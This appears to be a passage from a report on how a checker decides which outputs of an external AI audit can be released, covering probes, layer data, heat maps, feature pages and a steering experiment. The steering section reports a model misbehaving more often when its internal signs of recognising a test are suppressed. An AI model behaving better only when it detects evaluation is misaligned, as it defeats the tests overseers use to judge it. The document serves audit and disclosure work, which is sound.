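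An exception for the legal conversations would be reasonable. Even someone who knew that a particular person's conversation was among the four would learn only that the probe had probably classified it correctly. But the auditor doesn't need a separate figure for them, so it is quicker to merge money and legal problems into one group and report 20 of 26 correct.

An expert has to check the probe vector. The auditor supplied all its training examples, so the vector can't expose a user. The checker confirms from the code that the probe predicts labels written by people, not a number computed by the model, and then compares the vector with the rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. If there are a million of these and their directions are random, the closest will have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 by chance, so the checker looks for values well above that. Even if there are none,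 the vector stays inside, because its number of entries would reveal the model's width, which is secret. If the developer had already published the width, the checker could release the vector.

The file of layer inputs and outputs is the easiest to refuse. The layer has 4,096 inputs, so 5,000 suitable token positions are more than enough to solve for all its weights. That is also about 37 times the limit of 136 suggested earlier. Because the auditor wrote the text, a privacy check would not flag the file. To find out whether this layer helps the model recognise tests, the auditor can train one probe on the inputs and another on the outputs and report both accuracies.

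The heat map shows a user's 200-token message with an exact score over each word. Even if the auditor removed the words, someone could work out the message from the scores. The auditor can instead write a new message that produces a similar pattern and release that message's heat map, with the scores rounded to five shades.

The feature page describes a direction that is active on exam questions. The feature is based on 3,000 documents, but 14 of the 20 example texts come from the developer's training data, so they can't be released. The other six come from the auditor's transcripts and can be released. A person checks that the label doesn't repeat a private passage, and the auditor finds or writes 14 replacement texts that activate the feature.

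In the steering experiment, the model misbehaved in 12 of 200 trials normally and in 31 of 200 when the auditor suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Both figures are ordinary counts on prompts that the auditor wrote. Anthropic has already published results from a similar experiment, so the general method is public, which weakens any objection that the result could help competitors. Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues propose, the developer's dislike of a finding is no reason to withhold it. The steering vector itself is not released, for the same reason as the probe.

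The checker then considers the approved items together. Their numbers carry about 515 bits in total, roughly as much as 32 weights stored at 16 bits each, and most of this comes from the heat map. The example texts contain more information, but each comes from a public source or from the auditor.

Four of the six items were strangers or aliens, so this request would take far more expert time than a typical one at a statistical agency. The next request should be easier if the checker records the reasons for each decision. For example, a five-shade map of text that the auditor wrote could then count as a runner.
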